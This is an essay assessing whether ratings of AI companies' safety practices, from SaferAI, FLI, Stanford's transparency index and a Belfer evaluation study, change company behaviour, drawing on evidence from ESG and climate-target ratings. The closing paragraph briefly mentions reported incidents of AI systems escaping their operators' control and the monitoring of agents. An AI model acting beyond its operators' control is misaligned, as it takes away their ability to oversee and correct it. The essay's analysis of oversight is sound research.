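SaferAI's and FLI's rankings of five companies have a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.7, on a scale from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (reversed order). The two rankings agree on the places of Anthropic and OpenAI, differ by one place each on Google DeepMind and xAI, and differ by two on Meta. The squares of these differences add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The correlation for n companies is 1 - 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² - 1)), so for these five it is 1 - 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7.

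With only five companies, that is weak evidence of agreement. A random order would match FLI's at least this well about 12 percent of the time (14 of 120 possible orders). The two orders also differ only because of two close results. They would have been identical if Google DeepMind had scored three points higher with SaferAI and Meta 0.2 points higher with FLI.

The ratings also share evidence. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imported SaferAI's assessment and had its own reviewers grade it. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. This shared evidence explains some of the agreement between the ratings, but probably not much, because averaging FLI's letter grades without the frameworks domain leaves the five companies in the same order.

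AI Lab Watch's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.8 with FLI's. All three groups put Anthropic first, but Google DeepMind comes second, third or fourth depending on the group. A company can't learn much from these rankings about whether it leads or trails its competitors.

### Why Meta's place differs

On safety frameworks alone, FLI's reviewers and SaferAI agreed closely. The reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C and the other three companies a D+, which fits SaferAI's percentages well. Meta's two-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings was too small to show up in letter grades.

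Meta fell behind on the subjects that SaferAI doesn't rate. Google DeepMind got a higher grade than Meta in all five of FLI's other domains. Meta got a higher grade than xAI on risk assessment (D against F), but lower grades on governance (D- against C-) and information sharing (D against C+).

Part of xAI's 0.17-point lead over Meta came from answering FLI's survey, which Meta did not do. Taking part was one of six information-sharing indicators in that edition, so with equal weights it was worth up to about 0.11 points overall (4 ÷ 6 ÷ 6). xAI's answers may also have raised its governance score, since the survey had 15 questions on whistleblowing.

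Google DeepMind's low place in SaferAI's rating is also easy to explain. Campos told TIME that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. A company spokesperson complained that neither rating took all of its safety work into account. Both can be true, because SaferAI's rating is useful for judging a company's promises but not its research. Sustainability ratings of companies also disagree partly because they measure different things.

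FLI's December 2025 edition still ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth, as Fortune (2025) reported, but by the July 2026 edition Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had dropped to seventh, according to Axios. For the same five companies, SaferAI's later scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the first of these editions and 0.9 with the second. The rise doesn't show that the raters' methods were converging, because FLI had new evidence about xAI's conduct and SaferAI's scores were for frameworks that some companies had since replaced.

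### Better scores after bad ones

Between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI's score at SaferAI rose from 0 to 18 percent and Meta's from 14 to 22 percent. Low ratings may have shamed the companies into improving, but both had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, regardless of their ratings. SaferAI also made its method more detailed during this period, which may also have affected the scores.

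Over the same period, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lost points. Campos attributed Anthropic's loss partly to a policy change. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company dropped commitments on insider threats that would have applied to them. If SaferAI's first rating put any pressure on Anthropic, it was not enough to prevent the change.

Laws also make it hard to tell whether companies acted on the ratings in later years. In its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company preparing for a regulator would make many of the changes that raters ask for, whether or not it had read the ratings.

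Better evidence of a rater's influence would be something a company would not have produced without the rater. FLI's survey is a modest example, because the answers contain information that companies wrote down at FLI's request. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered it in mid-2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all answered by the 2026 edition, though xAI no longer took part.

### Stanford's transparency index

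A group of university researchers has gone much further with this approach. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models hosts, first appeared in October 2023 with the stated aim of getting developers to share more information. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on.)

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and energy), the model itself (including its risks and how the company tested them), and what happens after release (such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse). A company earns a point for each indicator where it discloses enough information. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that discloses a weak practice can score higher than one that keeps a good practice secret.

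| Edition | Companies scored | Reports prepared by companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. For the second edition they asked 19 developers to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators, and 14 did. The reports were made public, so a company could earn a point by disclosing something there for the first time.

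*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024, and that every company scored in both years released some. Several disclosed how much computing power they had used for training. Other disclosures were less impressive, such as statements that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

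Companies wrote reports at the request of the Foundation Model Transparency Index team and organised them around the index's questions. This is the strongest evidence that any AI rating has changed what companies do, because coincidence is a poor explanation for it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* claims only that the index drives improvement "in tandem with other interventions". Some of the 21-point rise in the average score also reflects a different group of companies, all of which had volunteered.

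### Why the scores fell again

In 2025 the average dropped by 17 points, to 40.69. The researchers had rewritten the test, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies had become that much more secretive. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and some of the others were stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

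Fewer companies took part as well. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and only seven prepared reports, half as many as before. They compiled reports for six more, including Anthropic, mostly from public sources. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The 2025 edition included xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and xAI tied for the lowest score, 14.

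None of these explanations is enough by itself. The addition of new companies can't explain why scores fell among those already rated. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A company's score also didn't depend only on whether it sent a report, since Meta sent one in both years, while Anthropic stopped after 2024 and lost only five points. A few companies did become less open. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so it is hard to say how much of the fall reflects a real decline in openness.

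Contact with the researchers still led companies to revise their disclosures in 2025. The researchers sent all 13 companies their initial scores, including those that had not prepared reports. Companies then clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. This increase made up nearly a quarter of the final average score, although a small part of it came from the researchers making their scoring more consistent.

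One of the resulting disclosures concerns the security of model weights, on which 11 of 16 companies had scored zero in the study of the White House pledges. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies now described how they prevent theft of their models, and credit their index with drawing out some of this information. The two studies covered different companies and set different tests, so the figures don't show how much disclosure changed, but they suggest that some of the earlier silence had little to do with protecting secrets.

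The index has had the least success where openness could harm a company. Companies earned only 15 percent of the available points on the properties of their training data, and Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing it. But IBM earned every point for the inputs used to build its model, which is good evidence that disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses and doesn't make frontier models.

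Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking puts pressure mainly on companies near the bottom. This doesn't explain xAI, which scored 14 and didn't prepare a report.

The researchers' independence is fairly well protected. Two of them scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final by then.

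### The whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report concerns and how the company will protect them when they do. Outsiders have good reason to want to read it, because employees can see whether a company keeps its promises and raters mostly can't.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded that had published its full policy. OpenAI did so after media reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. FLI's July recommendations came after the publication, so they can't have caused it. The press coverage is a more likely cause because it concerned the same rules that OpenAI then published, though FLI describes only the order of events.

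FLI urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had. OAISIS, a nonprofit that supports people at AI companies who want to report risks, had helped with the research. At about the same time, Stanford's index added an indicator for whether a company discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. Anthropic later published its policy.

Anthropic may have acted because of this pressure, but it had other reasons to publish. OpenAI had shown that a frontier company could do it. New laws were also starting to protect whistleblowers, which was one of the reasons Wan and colleagues gave for adding their indicator. Several groups made the same request in the same year, so even Anthropic might find it hard to say which of them had mattered. Anthropic's own account of how it decided would be much better evidence than the dates.

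If FLI had an influence, it was probably through its specific request rather than its grades. Three of the five indicators in its governance domain concerned whistleblowing. Yet Anthropic got an A-, the best governance grade of any company, while its whistleblowing policy was still private, and OpenAI got a C- with its policy published. A company looking only at the grades would have concluded that publishing made little difference.

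### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

The broadest study of whether companies act on outside findings covers evaluations of AI models rather than ratings of companies. Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

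Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning a test had found something about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as hazardous, so companies can't easily object that the number reflects someone else's idea of danger.

They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent.

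Governments did little more. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 percent) in some documented way, but they took binding action in only one case.

The 86 percent is the share of findings without a public, credited response, and companies may have fixed many more problems without saying so. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, and the study would still report 86 percent without a response. Companies may keep quiet because announcing a fix can reveal a weakness to attackers or invite a lawsuit. Some may also have found the problem themselves before the outside report appeared. Companies had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before publication.

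Even so, when a company fixes a problem without saying what it changed, the outside evaluator can't check whether the fix worked, and other companies can't learn from it. Casper and his co-authors conclude that public evidence of companies responding consistently, in ways others can attribute and verify, is limited. This is a narrower claim than saying that companies ignore what they are told.

A company may also sometimes be right to wait before adding a safeguard. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often fail to predict how a system will behave in real use, and that testing becomes less accurate as systems become more complex. A company might therefore reasonably respond to a single worrying result by running more tests first. Still, it could say publicly that it was doing so. All 154 findings met the criteria for significant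 risk, so it would be surprising if most were too uncertain to deserve a public reply.

The Belfer figure can't be applied to SaferAI's or FLI's ratings. If an evaluator gets a model to give dangerous advice, the company can fix the defect and retest, but a rater who reports that a framework has no risk tolerance is asking for a new promise, which the company's lawyers and executives may resist for years. Outsiders can see whether a framework has changed because companies publish the text, while a repair inside a model may be invisible to them. A similar study of ratings would need to compare each recommendation with the next version of each company's policy, and check whether companies that didn't receive the recommendation made the same change.

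Companies also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports companies publish with their models, and finds that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help test. Evaluators funded this way may hesitate to complain publicly that a company has not acted on their findings.

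Access for outside evaluators may be improving. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after that year's incidents, NPR reported, and six companies had signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The Belfer Center researchers also want formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and fix the problems, and for someone else to verify the fixes and follow up, as regulators do in industries such as drugs and transport.

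## What company ratings achieved in older industries

AI ratings are too new and cover too few companies to show reliably whether a bad grade changes a company's behavior. Ratings of companies' environmental and social records go back to the 1980s, so researchers have been able to compare rated companies with unrated ones and follow both for years.

### Polluters with poor ratings

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms with environmental ratings from a prominent independent agency. Investors used these ratings to choose responsible companies and avoid irresponsible ones. During the study period, the agency widened its coverage, so many firms got a first rating without asking for one. This made the test fairer, because firms that volunteer for a rating may already be planning to improve.

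Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms with poor ratings, particularly those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. They compared these firms with others that had better ratings or none. The poorly rated firms then improved their environmental performance more than the rest, mainly in heavily regulated industries and where cheap improvements were available. Some of this improvement may have happened anyway, since a firm rated in an unusually bad year tends to do better afterwards.

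Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied how rating a firm affects its competitors. They tracked toxic emissions at firms that KLD, an American agency, added to its environmental ratings between 2001 and 2004, and at firms it left out. According to an article from the business school Chicago Booth, both groups changed their emissions when more of their peers had ratings. Firms responded to their own poor ratings only in highly regulated or very competitive industries.

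American law requires many industrial plants to report their toxic emissions. The researchers could therefore measure results in pounds of emissions, without relying on the rating agency to judge whether its own ratings had worked.

### How the Science Based Targets initiative works

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), founded in 2015, is the closest parallel to an outside standard for AI companies' promises. *Healthcare procurement in the race to net-zero* lists its partners as the UN Global Compact and three nonprofits: the World Resources Institute, the World Wide Fund for Nature and CDP, which collects environmental data from companies. A company chooses to join, but SBTi decides whether its target for cutting greenhouse gases is ambitious enough.

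*The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) describes two main methods for setting a target. Under the first, a company cuts its total emissions by a fixed percentage of their starting level each year. To match a 1.5°C limit on warming, this has usually been 4.2 percent a year, or 42 percent over ten years. Under the second, the company follows a path set for its industry, because a cement maker can't cut emissions as quickly as a software firm. SBTi checks the target against these methods, publishes the company's name and reports on progress each year.

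These rules stop a company from picking whatever target is convenient. But SBTi certifies only that the target is ambitious enough and does not check the company's plan for reaching it. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have a similar limit.

The number of companies with SBTi-validated targets grew from about 4,200 in 2023 to around 7,200 in early 2025, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*. It reached 9,764 by the end of 2025, or 12,353 when SBTi included companies that had only committed to setting a target. So a voluntary standard can attract thousands of companies even when it is stricter than many would choose.

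### What happened to emissions

Many of these companies are on course to meet their targets. *Can Science-Based Targets Make the Private Sector Paris-Aligned?*, a review of early evidence, reports two analyses that assumed companies would cut emissions at a steady pace.

| Analysis | Companies | Targets behind schedule | Targets ahead | Already achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giesekam and colleagues | 81 | 35% | 44% | 21% |
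| SBTi | 297 | 42% | 49% | 9% |

The last column shows that some companies had reached their targets within the year SBTi approved them, so they may have been claiming credit for cuts they had already made. Combined totals can also mislead. Ruiz Manuel and Blok (2023), in *Quantitative evaluation of large corporate climate action initiatives shows mixed progress*, examined 102 large members of SBTi and of RE100, a similar initiative for renewable electricity. Together these companies cut the emissions from their own operations and purchased energy by 35.6 percent between 2015 and 2019, but a small number of heavy emitters made most of the cuts.

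To find out what the targets themselves achieved, researchers compare the change at companies that adopted one with the change at similar companies that did not. If adopters cut their emissions by 20 percent and the others by 15, the target accounts for at most 5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison with data on more than 700 firms. A small group of early adopters improved after four or five years, but tests of all adopters together did not always show an improvement. In some tests, firms with the lowest emissions for their industry improved more after adopting a target, while those with the highest did not improve. Most adopters had joined only in 2020 or 2021, so Sun and colleagues thought it too early for a definite conclusion.

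Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025), in *Firm Commitments*, found that the companies that most need to cut their emissions are the least likely to commit to doing so. Companies that commit do reduce their emissions afterwards, but they tended to have lower emissions to begin with, and the effect on all companies' emissions has been small.

*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) is more favourable, concluding that adopting a science-based target causes companies to cut emissions. Schüder and colleagues studied 3,113 listed firms and found improvements in only some kinds of emissions. Direct emissions improved, but the researchers found no effect on emissions from suppliers and customers. Emissions from purchased electricity improved when companies could count the renewable power they had contracted to buy, but the researchers found no effect when they used the average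 emissions of the local grid instead. Some companies may therefore have changed their electricity contracts more than their electricity use.

Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, studied longer-term promises, most of them to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Of 1,972 large companies, 70 had made such a promise by 2019 and 1,236 by 2024. The study found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts afterwards, though its estimates were consistent with gradual ones. Companies did improve some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the target. A target may therefore be part of a change the company has already decided on.

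The same study shows why an outside standard's effect is hard to measure. On basic climate management, companies without a target caught up with those that had one. If the standard helped make these practices normal for all companies, comparing those with and without a target would not detect that effect.

### Fees, funders and the dispute over offsets

SBTi charges companies to validate their targets, so it risks losing customers if it is strict. It can also claim success by pointing to a growing number of paying companies. SBTi later moved validation into a separate company that it owns, which separates the people who write the rules from those who apply them, but the fees still come from the companies under review.

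The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) has barred companies from using offsets to meet their targets. An offset is a credit for an emissions reduction made elsewhere, such as by protecting a forest, which the buyer counts against its own emissions. In April 2024 SBTi's board announced plans to let companies use these credits for emissions from their supply chains and from customers' use of their products. These emissions are often a company's largest and the hardest to control.

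Many SBTi staff objected that the board had bypassed the procedure for changing the standard, and called for the chief executive to resign. The board then clarified that the existing rules still applied. In July the chief executive announced his departure, citing personal reasons, and SBTi published a review of evidence that various kinds of carbon credit were not delivering the reductions they promised. Critics also asked whether funders who favoured carbon markets, such as the Bezos Earth Fund, had influenced the board. They did not prove it, but the suspicion damaged SBTi, because its approval is valuable only if people trust it.

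A nonprofit can therefore face pressure to weaken its own standard, much as a company can. The formal procedure helped because staff and outsiders could point to the rule the board had skipped. On 11 June 2026, SBTi published a new version of its net-zero standard after several rounds of consultation, and the law firm Slaughter and May expects it to make companies more accountable. Hans (2026) says in *Intent to integrity* that the old version left open how companies would carry out their long-term pledges, and that the new one partly addresses this.

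### Why sustainability ratings disagree

Investors also use general ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29 percent of the variation in another's (0.54²). Credit ratings, which measure something much more clearly defined, correlate at 0.99.

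To explain the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and worked out how each agency combined them. They then divided the disagreement into three parts. The last column of the table below gives examples from the AI ratings described earlier.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG ratings | Similar difference between AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
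| Measurement: raters assess the same thing differently | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | SaferAI scored the security a company promised, and AI Lab Watch how far it was preparing for the strongest attackers |
| Scope: raters cover different things | 38% | Only one rater includes lobbying | FLI covers research and lobbying, and SaferAI only the framework |
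| Weight: raters give the same thing different importance | 6% | One rater counts labour practices more heavily than lobbying | Governance is a quarter of SaferAI's total and a sixth of FLI's |

Agreeing on weights would have removed very little of the disagreement among ESG ratings, although critics often attack a rating's weights first because they look arbitrary and are easy to change. If AI ratings are similar, raters should work harder to agree on what counts as evidence of, for example, good security. Weights still matter for close results, such as the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings.

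Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". A firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in others, perhaps because the analysts' overall view of the firm influenced each score. FLI's reviewers could easily make the same mistake, since they judge the same company in several domains. Having different people grade different domains would reduce the risk.

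When rating agencies disagree, their ratings have less influence because a company hears conflicting messages about what to improve. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that forcing agencies to use one method would lock in an imperfect measure, which firms could then manipulate, and discourage work on better ones.

### The Access to Medicine Index

Most ESG agencies sell their ratings to investors. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit funded by governments and charitable foundations, publishes its ratings for anyone to use. Since 2008 it has ranked about twenty of the largest drug companies on what they do to get medicines to people in poorer countries. Like FLI, it asks the companies for evidence, and most of them now routinely take part.

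Over successive editions, the foundation has reported that more companies plan how poorer countries will get a new drug while still developing it. This change in practice counts for more than a better-written policy. The index may well have helped, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence comes mainly from the foundation's own comparisons, and because the foundation rates nearly all the largest companies, there is no similar unrated group to compare them with. Governments, health charities and patients' groups were pressing for the same changes.

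### How a rating reaches a company

A bad rating could make it harder or more expensive for a company to raise money from investors. The evidence on how investors respond to climate promises is mixed. Bauer, Offner and colleagues found that green pledges raised share prices and predicted sizable cuts in emissions. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements of emissions targets and found that share prices tended to fall, and fell further when the announcement was more credible. The firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more, so investors may have seen that these firms were serious and that the cuts would be expensive.

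Lenders can act more directly, but they don't always get the result they intend. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) found that banks with climate commitments lent less to high-emitting firms. Those firms borrowed less, invested less and became smaller, but their emissions did not fall afterwards. The paper also found signs of greenwashing, which means making a firm look greener than it is.

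**Customers and staff.** A large buyer can require its suppliers to meet an outside standard, and SBTi's free database makes it easy to check which of them have a target. Employees can press for change from inside or leave. Commenters said that people had made career decisions based on Anthropic's pause promise, which suggests that staff pressure could matter in AI. Jiang and colleagues name executive pay linked to ESG goals as one reason firms set targets that their investors dislike.

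Both studies of toxic emissions found that poorly rated firms responded more in highly regulated industries, where a bad rating may be a sign that inspections, fines or stricter rules are coming. Jiang and colleagues add that some firms set climate targets because they expect to benefit once regulation arrives. Ratings and regulation therefore seem to work better together, though Bolton and Kacperczyk found fewer company commitments in countries whose governments had made national commitments.

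Companies also watch their rivals, which would explain why unrated polluters changed when their competitors were rated. Ratings could work this way even if nobody outside the industry read them.

### How ratings go wrong

A company can raise its score while neglecting what the score is meant to measure. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on one rating might reach its target this way. A company can also comply only on paper, as high emitters may have done when their banks cut lending. Companies can do either without lying. For example, if a rater gives marks for having a risk committee, a company can set one up and never let it overrule anybody.

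*Board reform versus profits*, a study of Canadian companies, found that firms criticised in governance ratings became less likely to adopt the recommended practices when their profits fell below their targets. According to *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), praise can also discourage firms from behaviour that society disagrees about, because the rating draws attention to it. FLI's credit for endorsing a ban on superintelligence could have this effect on a company that supports the ban but doesn't want a public fight about it.

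Raters can also become dependent on the companies they rate. SBTi relies on their fees. Investors pay ESG agencies, but the agencies still need companies to disclose information. AI raters such as SaferAI and FLI are in much the same position as ESG agencies. A company can punish a rater by declining to answer its next survey, and faces no penalty for doing so.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

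Ratings seem to have worked best on companies that faced regulation and could improve cheaply. Some of the improvements AI raters ask for are cheap, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or stating which models a limit covers, and a poor rating might well be enough to prompt these. Security against state-backed attackers or a pause of several months costs far more, and the older studies offer no evidence that a poor rating alone would make a company pay for either. Regulation has begun in California and the EU, so ratings may have more influence now than when SaferAI and FLI started rating companies.

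There are only about ten leading AI companies, so each is easy to notice, name and compare. But researchers can't repeat Chatterji and Toffel's test, because one unusual company could change the result and nearly all the companies are rated, which leaves too few similar unrated ones for comparison.

Strong rivalry could make ratings more or less effective. Polluters responded when their peers were rated, and AI companies compete for staff and customers who may care about safety. But they also compete on speed, and several of their frameworks let them take account of rivals' weaker safeguards. A company might then learn from a rating how little its competitors are doing. Ratings could also lead Anthropic to do more, because its current policy promises more protection when there is strong evidence that competitors have it. Outside raters are well placed to supply some of that evidence, at least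 where companies publish enough about their safeguards.

The greatest difference is that researchers could check environmental ratings against the amount of pollution, whereas AI ratings mostly concern disasters that haven't happened. Near misses, such as the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's Attorney General, are a partial substitute. If every company had to count such events in the same way and publish the totals, raters would have at least one result to check their grades against. The counts would also need careful checking, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely monitors them.
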